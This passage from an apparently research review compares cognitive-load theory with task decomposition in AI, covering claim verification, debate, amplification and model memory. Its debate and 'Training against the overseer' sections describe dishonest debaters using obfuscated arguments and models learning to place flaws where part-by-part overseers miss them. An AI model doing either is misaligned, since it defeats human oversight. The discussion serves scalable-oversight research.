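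To test this, they built texts from one to nine sentences and had a model split each text into a fixed number of claims. They measured performance with F1, a score that reaches 1 when the verifier makes no mistakes. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 with no splitting and 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 with no splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. This supports the claim in Prediction 4 that parts can be too small as well as too large. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise finds that the best size depends on the verifier.

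#### What goes missing

Some of the extra noise comes from lost relations, as we would expect from Prediction 5. Hu and colleagues examined cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after it was split. Some splits left out causes, comparisons, contrasts or background details. Others contained vague pronouns, repeated themselves or changed the meaning.

*VeriFact* (2025) gives the example of an answer that said the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if people stopped wanting it for jewellery. A widely used splitting method extracted the claim about the drop but left out the condition. A verifier that checks that claim is judging something the answer never asserted.

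One remedy is to rewrite each small claim so that it makes sense alone, but Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) point out in *DNDSCORE* that this works against the purpose of splitting. The rewritten claim about gold includes the condition again, so it has more than one part, and the verifier has to know which part to check. They also find that factuality scores depend on which combination of methods researchers choose.

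Turning a claim into questions can also introduce errors. If a claim says a company recalled a drug because of side effects, the question "When did the company recall the drug?" assumes there was a recall. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, improved results by 2% to 5% with a method that avoids such assumptions. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions were about side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the central fact.

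These losses can sometimes be avoided. *VetScore* (2026) checked how a system had split 120 passages of answers about animal health and found problems in only 11. Nearly all the problems were minor, and no split left anything out. Better splitting can also recover much of the lost accuracy. When Hu and colleagues had a model find and repair errors in the fine split, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its score on whole responses. Improving the message between calls also reduced the harm in the mathematics pipelines.

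#### Giving each part its own evidence

Even a well-written small claim may not help if the verifier has to search through the same evidence each time. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this with 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. They split these into 1,169 smaller claims, and human annotators marked the sentences relevant to each one.

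Splitting claims into smaller ones brought a significant improvement only when each small claim appeared next to its own evidence. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every small claim, splitting did not help and often did harm. Cognitive load theory would predict this, because the repeated evidence adds reading without adding information. However, in the main version of the test the model also received the correct verdict on each small claim, so the improvement is close to a best case. When a model supplied the verdicts instead, Akhter and colleagues found that a cautious "unverified" did less damage to the final answer than a confident mistake.

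The fact-checking studies broadly support both halves of Prediction 5. Splitting a text exposes false details that a verifier judging the whole can miss, but it also hides conditions and causes that the verifier could have used. However, the prediction is mainly about verifiers approving a text whose parts are all true but whose connections are false. In these studies, most of the lost relations instead led the verifier to misjudge an accurate text or check the wrong claim. Researchers could study whether verifiers approve false connections by taking accurate texts and changing only a "because" or an "if".

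### Specialists who each rule out one answer

Some judgements can be divided between people without losing anything important. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. Given a list of possible diagnoses, a cardiologist may be unable to pick the right one but still be sure that it isn't the heart disease. The paper's method sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who judges only the option in their own field.

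Suppose there are K options and a specialist has ruled one of them out. If the model avoids the ruled-out options a fraction q of the time, its accuracy is estimated by

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A model that guesses at random avoids the ruled-out option 75% of the time, so its estimate is 25%, which is correct. But each specialist's label carries less information than an ordinary correct answer, so at 70% accuracy the researchers would need almost four times as many labels to get an equally precise estimate.

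The method works because exactly one option is right, so each specialist can judge one option without knowing about the others. It would fit less well if a patient's symptoms came from a heart problem and a lung problem together. The method measures how often a model is right overall, but it usually can't confirm that a particular answer is right. Overall accuracy is enough for Yin and colleagues' purpose, which is to evaluate and improve a system, but an overseer deciding whether to act on one diagnosis also needs evidence about that diagnosis.

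### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A model that aims to get its work accepted may also choose how to split the argument. One proposed way to deal with this is debate, in which two models argue for different answers before a human judge and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. In recursive versions, the models split an argument into smaller claims, and the judge follows only one branch down to a claim simple enough to decide. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an argument fully broken into steps that a person can judge may be far too long even for the models to write out.

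In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can exploit the format by giving a long argument in which a few steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which ones. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simple example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A computer can show that the number has smaller prime factors without finding them, which is much harder. The dishonest debater claims that there are none and picks some number X. The argument has two steps:

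1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one step must be false, but can't say which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can also complain that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the two complaints look much alike to a judge.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a judge, who could learn that factors are hard to find. They had more trouble with physics puzzles, where a dishonest debater can repeatedly choose a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. But each sub-claim sounds like something an honest person would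 say, and the honest debater can't point to a false one.

Prediction 5 does not cover this problem, because the flaw may lie inside a single step, where a part-by-part overseer could find it. The difficulty is the number of steps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, an overseer who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust such an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly, or so robust that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

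The researchers had already found a remedy for the kind of error that Prediction 5 describes. A dishonest debater could make several true statements that together gave a false impression, leaving the honest debater no single statement to attack. The researchers therefore added a question to every round asking which answer the statements supported when taken together, so that the judge could examine the relation between the statements separately.

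#### Prover-estimator debate

The AI Security Institute has presented prover-estimator debate as a response to the obfuscated arguments problem. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover must then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of two steps must be false and neither side knows which, the estimator can express doubt about both. The prover then can't reliably show which estimate is wrong, so the dishonest argument loses its advantage.

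The guarantee needs an assumption called stability, roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Few judges could tell 99.9% from 99% for a single step. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence would be more stable, as long as they really are separate.

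### Parts that still need judgement

Pieces of evidence about whether an AI system is safe often aren't independent of each other. Bowkis and colleagues warn that many small checks may all depend on one assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to one in ten.

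They give several reasons to expect such links between studies when AI agents do the research. The agents may share weights and training data, the people who review their work may share biases, and the studies may use the same methods. An overseer could look for these links by comparing the studies two at a time, but this may miss some, because a group of studies can depend on one another even if no two of them do. For example, if two fair coins are flipped and a third result records whether they match, every pair of results is independent, yet any two determine the third.

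An agent could pick out a few key studies so that a person has fewer links to consider. But the person then has to trust the agent's choice, which is also hard to check.

Splitting can also leave parts that are as hard to judge as the whole. One part of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a much larger one. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate everything that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of safety research.

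Ought's judges disagreed widely even about short steps, so a small part is not necessarily an easy one.

### Proofs that split cleanly

Computer-checked mathematics has none of these difficulties with combining the parts. For example, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that consists of thousands of smaller theorems.

Such a proof is easy to divide because the interface between its parts is an exact statement. One agent can write down a lemma, a smaller result that the main proof needs, and other agents can use it before anyone has proved it, without knowing how its proof will work. If the lemma holds only under some condition, the statement includes that condition, and anyone who uses the lemma must show that the condition is met. In the answer about gold, nobody noticed that the "if" had disappeared, but a proof checker would reject a step that left out a condition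 it needed.

The checker also examines every step, including those that combine the lemmas, so a dishonest author can't rely on the overseer checking only a sample. It doesn't matter if the agents share weights and make the same mistakes, because the checker doesn't count their agreement as evidence.

People still have to check that the computer has proved the right theorem because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a formal statement may not match the informal claim it is supposed to express. This is fairly easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. It is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement lists many families of groups along with 26 exceptions. A mistake in the definition of one group could change the theorem's meaning. The proof checker can't detect such a mistake, so a mathematician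 has to read the definitions and the final statement together.

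## Amplification: training models on decomposed work

A pipeline that splits a task doesn't change the model, so the next task has to go through the pipeline too. Distillation changes the model's weights by training it on answers built from many small calls, and the model may later give such answers in one call. A model trained this way is the closest counterpart to a student who remembers what a teacher taught in parts.

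### What each model learns from

In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, two models train at the same time. X answers questions, and H′ is a stand-in for the human expert H. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a question with X's help, and software records every sub-question and answer.
2. H′ trains on these records and learns to predict what H would ask and answer.
3. H′ answers many new questions in H's place, again with help from X. Software keeps only the questions and the final answers.
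4. X trains on these pairs.

The stand-in, H′, saves the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. It has to keep training, though, because the answers it receives change as X improves.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from the easiest questions, which H can answer without help. In each later round, H and the copies of X together need to be only a little better than X alone, but even that isn't guaranteed. Most of Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipelines would have trained the model on worse answers than its own, even with re-grounding.

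*AGISF Week 4* compares the loop to AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through many possible moves, which is the amplification, and then trains to choose the same move without the search, which is the distillation. Unlike chess, where the rules determine who has won, amplification has no standard other than how the expert splits questions and combines answers, so a flaw in the expert's method ends up in X's weights. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as a safeguard, the human also inspects the current model during training, with that model's help.

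### The first experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic tasks. In one, X gets a table that maps each of 64 items to another item, and has to compute where an item ends up after dozens of moves. To find where it ends up after 20 moves, H asks where it ends up after 10, and then where that second item ends up after 10 more.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Those models needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H for each task.

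H was a short program in these experiments, because the researchers already knew how to split every question. The tasks were also unusually easy to decompose. In the table task, one sub-question passes a single item to the next, and nothing else about the earlier moves matters. The experiment therefore showed that the loop can work when the interfaces between sub-questions are perfect, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it provided no evidence about whether people can split messier questions.

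### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a much messier task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until there was a single summary of the book. For context, each call also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.

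People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better of two summaries by the model, and the researchers used these choices for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. The raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at the higher levels was itself a set of summaries. This made oversight practical, since reading and summarising a book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

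For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but averaged much higher. The model's whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any of the separate levels.

Some of the loss occurred because the meaning of one passage depended on others. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage containing the request and reported that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater at the next level, who saw the summary without the passage, would have had no reason to object. Prediction 5 describes this kind of failure, which here would also have affected the training.

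Other losses were harder to trace to one passage. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a summary, even if together they are what the book is about. Readers complained that the model confused characters and listed events without a story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency. The six non-fiction books did much better than the novels and had five of the seven highest average ratings. This fits Prediction 1 if chapters depend on each other more in novels than in non-fiction, though six books is a small sample.

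Training on the whole tree did not help. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop or rule out a bug. One possible cause is that feedback gets worse higher in the tree, because raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

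"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" did not attempt the distillation step. A single model that went straight from book to summary would have needed a far larger context window than GPT-3 had.

### How errors grow

Suppose a question splits into three subquestions, each of those into three more, and each of those into three again. Answering it takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls. If each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, all 40 are right 0.99⁴⁰ = 66.9% of the time. Checking or voting can change this figure a lot.

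| What happens at each call | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 66.9% |
| A checker catches 80% of wrong answers, and the model tries again | 92.2% |
| Majority vote among three attempts | 98.8% |
| Any number of votes, but half of the errors recur on every attempt | at most 81.8% |

The second row assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer. The third assumes that software can tell when two answers agree, which it couldn't do for summaries of a novel. The misreading of "her hand" probably belongs in the last row, since every attempt would have lacked the same context.

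The figures give the chance that no call goes wrong, which is a stricter requirement than a good final answer. A book summary can still be good if it contains a mistake about a minor character, but one wrong item in the table task makes everything after it wrong.

The training loop works up from the simplest questions, using X's own answers in place of the lower levels, so it never runs all 40 calls for one question. If X is exactly as accurate as the answers it trains on, its accuracy falls from 99.0% on the simplest questions to 96.1%, 87.8% and finally 66.9%, the same as for the full tree. In practice X may do worse, because it learns imperfectly, or better, because random mistakes in the training data partly cancel out. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. Their H also checked the sub-answers and returned a question mark when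 they contradicted each other.

The decline is steep with a weaker model. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 evaluate functions defined by two calls to simpler functions. When the work was split into separate calls, GPT-3 got 22% right at one level of nesting, 5.7% at two and 0.9% at three. Accuracy fell more slowly on nested sums, where the steps form a single chain, from 66% to 39% to 17%. Splitting still beat answering directly at every level.

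This comparison with direct answers is the one that matters for training. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly can learn from a tree that is right on 66.9% of them, but the tree's answers would mostly mislead a model that already gets 80% right.

### A model that learns from its own parts

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the loop with no human in it. A model solves small problems, a fixed rule joins its answers into an answer to a larger problem, and the model trains on the result. It then moves on to even larger problems.

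One task is to find a route through a grid of rooms. The model starts with single rooms, then trains on its own answers as each round adds another room, up to 13. Joining the routes never introduces an error, so every error comes from the model. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, and one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%. If errors in each room were independent and training added none, the averages would be about 96% and 25%. Training on its own answers therefore lowered even the stronger model's average by about 15 percentage points.

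In the other two tasks, splitting the problem separates parts that depend on each other. To add long numbers, the rule splits them into blocks, and the model adds each block separately. For 1160 + 2245, the model finds that 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and the rule joins these to make 33105. The right answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry into the next block. Training on such answers improved the model at first, then made it worse. When Shin and colleagues removed every problem with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving. It also learned to solve sums with those carries, apparently because it had practised carrying inside the blocks.

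The same remedy failed on the third task, finding the longest run of one symbol in a string. Joining 01111 to 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the rule gives four, the length of the longer separate run. Filtering removed the wrong answers but left the model with no examples in which joining the halves creates a longer run. Accuracy on such examples fell to nearly zero once the new run was three symbols longer than the longest in either half.

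Both results support Prediction 1. The contrast between them also shows that a developer who discards problems with crossing relations will get accurate training data, but the model will learn to handle those relations only if it can do so from another source.

Shin and colleagues also tested more practical tasks, including writing chains of text-processing commands in which each command works on the previous one's output. Training on composed answers worked better than training on the model's direct answers, and it helped even with chains longer than those in training. It helped less with commands that had never appeared in a training chain, although the model could use each one on its own.

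### Does practice on the parts produce the whole?

The loop always trains X on answers to whole questions. Developers might hope to train a model only on the parts instead and let it combine them by itself.

In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small transformers on fragments of a chain, then tested whether they could write out the full chain with the right values. In one fragment, for instance, B is always A plus 1, and in another, C is always B plus 2. The models nearly always calculated each value correctly from the one before, but without an example in the prompt, they almost never wrote the letters in the right order. Adding a single worked example of the full chain often fixed this, provided the training fragments were at least about 30% as long as the chain.

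The failure without an example is less surprising than it sounds, because the training fragments had random letters mixed in, which gave the models little basis for knowing which letter came next. Still, splitting a task can lose both the relations between neighbours and the overall plan, and the result shows that these models lacked only the plan.

#### Reinforcement learning on parts and on combinations

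Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 functions that transform a string of text, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". They then rewarded the model for right answers, either on single functions or on pairs in which one function works on the other's output. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

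The model trained on single functions reached about 90% on them but stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer chains. The model trained on pairs reached 64% on pairs, about 30% on chains of three and 15% on chains of four, although it had never trained on chains that long.

The training method mattered as much as the material. When Yuan and colleagues trained a third model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it scored only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* likewise reports that imitating correct solutions helps early and then stalls. This is a difficulty for amplification, since X in the original scheme learns by imitation. However, Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to use the amplified system to provide a reward instead. Shin and colleagues found that a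 short period of imitating composed answers can prepare a model for reinforcement learning on problems it would otherwise almost never solve.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with lists, trees and other data structures. Training on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, did little for sequences of operations, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was widest on a task in which separate branches of work have to merge. A model trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly, but its score on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the task got longer. Training on sequences also meant more operations per problem, but the extra practice can't explain why this model failed, since it had already mastered the operations.

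He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and C measures how well practice on single steps covers the situations that arise in the whole task. For a task with T steps, C is at least T. With 40 steps and an error rate of 1%, the best possible guarantee is a failure rate of at most 40%, compared with 33.1% in the example with independent errors. C is larger when the whole task leads to situations that were rare during practice. When branches merge, some situations may never have come up during practice, and then even perfect accuracy on single steps gives no guarantee for the whole task.

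Other studies mostly agree. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained mathematics problems so that each needed the previous answer. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. The main exception is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which reports that separately trained coding skills combined without further practice, perhaps because the combined problem required only merging two pieces of code, not a new line of reasoning.

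Researchers disagree about how much a model must have seen before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), rewards on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already trained on examples with two parts. Yuan and colleagues needed no such examples. The most likely reason is that their rewarded problems had only two parts. A model sometimes solves such problems by itself, and it needs some correct answers to earn rewards it can learn from.

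#### The missing group

The research on people had no group that learned the parts and went straight to the test. These experiments include one, the models that practised only single operations. Those models did badly even when the steps came one after another, although part-task training did people no harm on tasks of that kind.

The parts are still worth learning first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning produces new combinations only in models that already have the component skills. Yuan and colleagues found that practice in combining string functions helped a model with number puzzles only if it already knew the basic steps of those puzzles. These results support Prediction 2 much better than the pipelines did, because a model trained on the parts keeps that knowledge in its weights and can use it on the whole task, as a student uses what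 they have learned.

### Tasks that suit amplification

Tasks like the grid routes and command chains are the best candidates for amplification, because the model is already reliable on the parts, each part's output is short and exact, and the rule for combining them gives the right answer whenever the parts are right. The structure of the task may matter too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learned to solve arithmetic puzzles with evenly balanced parts before those that needed a long, unbalanced series of steps. Formal proofs should also suit amplification, because a proof checker can remove wrong answers before the model trains on them.

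Christiano and colleagues had harder tasks in mind, such as comparing two designs for a public transit system. They suggest asking separately about usefulness, cost and risks. The sub-answers only need to be helpful, and several rough estimates might well be better than a snap judgement. But the routes affect how many people travel, which affects cost and usefulness, so the sub-questions depend on each other. There is also no answer key for checking whether the combined judgement is worse than a direct one, and if the reasoning contains an obfuscated argument, neither checks nor votes will reliably keep the flaw out of the training data.

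Researchers could now run the experiment that Wu and colleagues could not, because current context windows can hold a whole book. They could train a model to produce the tree's summaries directly from whole books, then compare its summaries with those the same model writes without this training, using both novels and non-fiction. If the tree loses the relations between chapters, the training should help more with non-fiction, and it might make the model worse at summarizing novels.

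## Where models differ from learners

A model trained on decomposed work is at least somewhat like a student, because it keeps what it has learned. But most of the experiments on models involved no training, and without training the comparison with students fails in several ways. These failures affect only some of the predictions.

### Learning and performing

If a student studies a worked example on Monday and takes a test without it on Friday, the score depends on what has reached long-term memory. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new experiences keep changing human memory, while models are static after training.

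Scores during practice and scores on a test a few days later could easily favour different teaching methods. Having a worked solution in view will help almost any student with a similar problem, including one who will remember none of it by the later test. A student who has to produce the answer without help may do worse during practice but better on that test. Few-shot experiments measure only the immediate benefit of examples, because the model answers with them still in view.

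This difference weakens Prediction 3 the most. Cognitive load theory explains expertise reversal by the effect of redundant material on learning, and a model that is only answering a question isn't learning. Examples can still change its answers, but probably because they are evidence about the task. The difference also removes part of the basis for Prediction 2, because solving the pieces in separate calls gives the model no new schemas. It doesn't undermine the claim that some later step has to deal with the relations between the pieces.

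Predictions 1 and 5 hardly depend on learning, because they concern the information a solver or overseer has when it answers. Halford and colleagues' concept of relational complexity also concerns what people can process at one time, whether or not they remember it afterwards, so it is easier to apply to models than most teaching research is.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by letting students keep the example during the test, or by training a model on the examples and then testing it without them.

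### Holding information and using it

People can handle only a few new elements at once. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) was the first attempt to find a similar limit in a language model. It used the n-back task, in which the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. ChatGPT's performance fell as n rose from 1 to 3, and the paper concluded that the model has a capacity limit like a person's.

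*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) suggests that some of these failures occur because the model misunderstands the task. Given the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B consistently did the 1-back task instead. If a person did that, we would assume they had misunderstood the instructions. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through, as its mistakes piled up in the conversation. Llama 3.1 70B understood the task, and after seeing solved sequences for every level up to 10-back, it retrieved the letter ten places back 72% of the time.

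Newer models do even better. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20. The models were close to perfect on all ten tasks, including n-back. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also did well, although Hu and Lewis had found that a closely related model retrieved the right letter only 14% of the time on 2-back. Scores evidently depend a lot on how researchers present the task, so we shouldn't put much trust in any single figure for a model's "capacity".

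A more basic objection to these memory tests is that models can usually look up the answer. People see the letters or digits one at a time and have to remember them, but *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers usually put everything in the model's context. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls the context window a passive, read-only buffer, in contrast to human working memory, which actively selects and transforms information.

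#### How models fail

Models can have all the information they need and still use it badly. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models that answered without reasoning first. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly. But when they had to respond only to the middle letter of a string, and the other letters called for a different response, they were right only about 40% to 60% of the time. People usually score above 90%. The models may simply have been bad at finding the middle of a string, and reasoning models might do much better.

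Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, examined the internals of 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters as they did the n-back task. The models' most common mistake was to accept lures as matches. Lures are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. On 2-back, the models accepted a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

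These errors could occur because the model attends to the wrong letter, or because it finds the right letter but information about other letters interferes with its decision. When the models missed a true match, the parts of the network that mattered most for the task were usually attending to the right letter. When the models mistook a lure for a match on 2-back, a simple classifier that read their internal activations could still recognise 95% of those cases as lures, so the activations contained information that the models' answers made little use of.

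Gong then tested how changes to the models affected sensitivity, a score that is 0 for guessing and rises as a model gets better at telling matches from non-matches. Sensitivity rose by a median of only 0.05 when Gong concentrated the models' attention more sharply, but by 0.60 when Gong removed half of the information about the other letters' identities. With the second change, the largest model scored 3.38 on 3-back, up from 1.60 and above its normal 2.42 on the easier 2-back. This change tests the cause but is not a practical remedy, because the researcher has to know which letter is the right one.

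If interference is the main problem, giving a model less text at once still makes sense, but for a different reason than with people. The harm depends on how much of the other text resembles what the model needs, so a long document full of unrelated material may do less harm than a short one with ten similar clauses. Prediction 1 still follows, because splitting a task where few relations cross the split also removes competing text. Prediction 4's claim about size is weaker, because there may be no fixed number of elements that a model of a given strength can handle.

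#### Old information and new

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested a different kind of interference. Each prompt gave a value to each of 46 categories, such as "impressionism" for visual art, and then kept changing the values. As the number of values per category rose from three to 300, accuracy across 39 models fell from 94% to 25% on the first value and from 94% to 3% on the latest.

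Chattaraj and Raj cite earlier research that found that, in people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse, though they note that this depends on the type of task. Every model they tested showed the opposite pattern. The models' ability to recall first values was also only weakly correlated with their ability to recall the latest ones (r = 0.21, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.49). OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models at recalling first values and 35th at recalling the latest. If both tasks drew on one limited capacity, we'd expect a model that was good at one to be good at the other.

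In a long call, a model may use a figure that it or the user has since corrected. Splitting the task prevents this if each new call receives only the current figures, a reason for splitting that the teaching research doesn't give. MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, worked this way, passing on the current arrangement of the disks but not the history of the game.

#### A better counterpart to working memory

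Wang and Tomlin's team also tried to make models forget as people do. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory mostly didn't work. The researchers then had the models write at most four short notes about the material and answer questions from the notes alone. This usually brought their scores much closer to people's, though they made different mistakes. After getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for models using notes, which often left off the end of the list.

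Answering from notes takes two model calls, with very little information passing between them. The closest thing to human working memory in these systems may therefore be the message between calls rather than the context window. This would explain why the mathematics pipelines of Bu and colleagues showed such large losses even though every problem fit easily into the context window.

A model overseer with the whole work in its context has no such bottleneck, so the part of the argument for Prediction 5 that rests on human limits doesn't apply to it. The rest still applies, because an overseer that never receives the second meeting invitation can't notice that it conflicts with the first, however good its memory is.

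### Copies that make the same mistakes

A model that has gone wrong can start again without its earlier history, whereas a person can't forget the last ten minutes. This is valuable because the mistakes in a model's history mislead it. When Hu and Lewis filled Gemma 2 27B's history with answers to the wrong n-back task, the model became more and more likely to continue with the wrong task.

Developers can also run many copies and compare their answers, but this helps only if the copies make different mistakes. If one copy misses 20% of the errors in a piece of work, and half of those are errors that every copy misses, even a hundred copies will miss 10% of the errors.

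Copies of a model share more mistakes on some tasks than on others. They rarely made the same mistake in MAKER's puzzle, but they are much more likely to do so when they all lack the same context, as with the misread request in *Pride and Prejudice*.

Models can share mistakes, as people can, especially people with the same training. Using models from different developers may not prevent this. All 39 models in Chattaraj and Raj's study had more trouble with the latest values than with the first ones. That is only indirect evidence of shared mistakes, because two models can have the same weakness but fail on different questions.

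This difference mainly affects Prediction 4. Voting can make very small steps work well even for a strong model, and teaching has no equivalent. But voting can't fix a badly divided task. If a part is missing a relation it needs, every copy working on that part is missing it too, so Predictions 1 and 2 still hold. The second half of Prediction 5 also holds, because a hundred copies that each see only one part will all miss a conflict with another part.

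### Training against the overseer

Teaching research assumes that the learner is trying to learn. Students sometimes study only what will be on the test, but the people in these experiments had no reason to make a wrong answer look right. A model trained on an overseer's approval is rewarded for doing so whenever it fools the overseer.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports. One hundred contain an error within a part, and another hundred contain an error between parts. An overseer who checks the parts separately catches 90 of the first kind and 20 of the second. The approved reports then contain 10 errors within parts and 80 between them, so the check has raised the share of errors between parts from 50% to 89%. If developers train the model on the approved reports, most of the mistakes it learns from will be the kind this overseer usually misses, even if the model has no intent to evade the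 check.

A more capable model might also learn to put a doubtful step where the division into parts hides it. None of the experiments on part-by-part oversight tested this.

This difference makes the second half of Prediction 5 more worrying and the first half less reliable. Small portions may make ordinary errors within a part easier to find, but after enough training against that check, the remaining errors will be the ones it misses. Tests with planted errors could then make the overseer look much better than it is. Prediction 1 still applies to a model that is simply solving a task. But if the model chooses the cuts and benefits from hiding something, the number of relations that cross a cut is no longer fixed by the task.

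### Do models have cognitive load?

Some researchers propose that something inside a model corresponds to cognitive load, and that we can measure it. This is a stronger claim than saying that models and students respond to similar changes.

The pilot study by Shang and colleagues used two measures on one model, Mistral-7B. The first was attention entropy, which shows how widely the model spreads its attention:

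H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and log N when it is spread evenly over N tokens. On arithmetic problems of equal length, average entropy rose from 4.44 at the easiest of four difficulty levels to 6.10 at the hardest. Assuming natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over about 446. When the model also had reasoning steps to read, entropy at the hardest level fell to 5.92, although the text was longer. Shang and colleagues suggest that reasoning groups the information so that the model has fewer pieces to consider at once.

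Even if entropy measured load perfectly, we wouldn't know at what value the load becomes too high. Students' ratings of their own load have the same problem.

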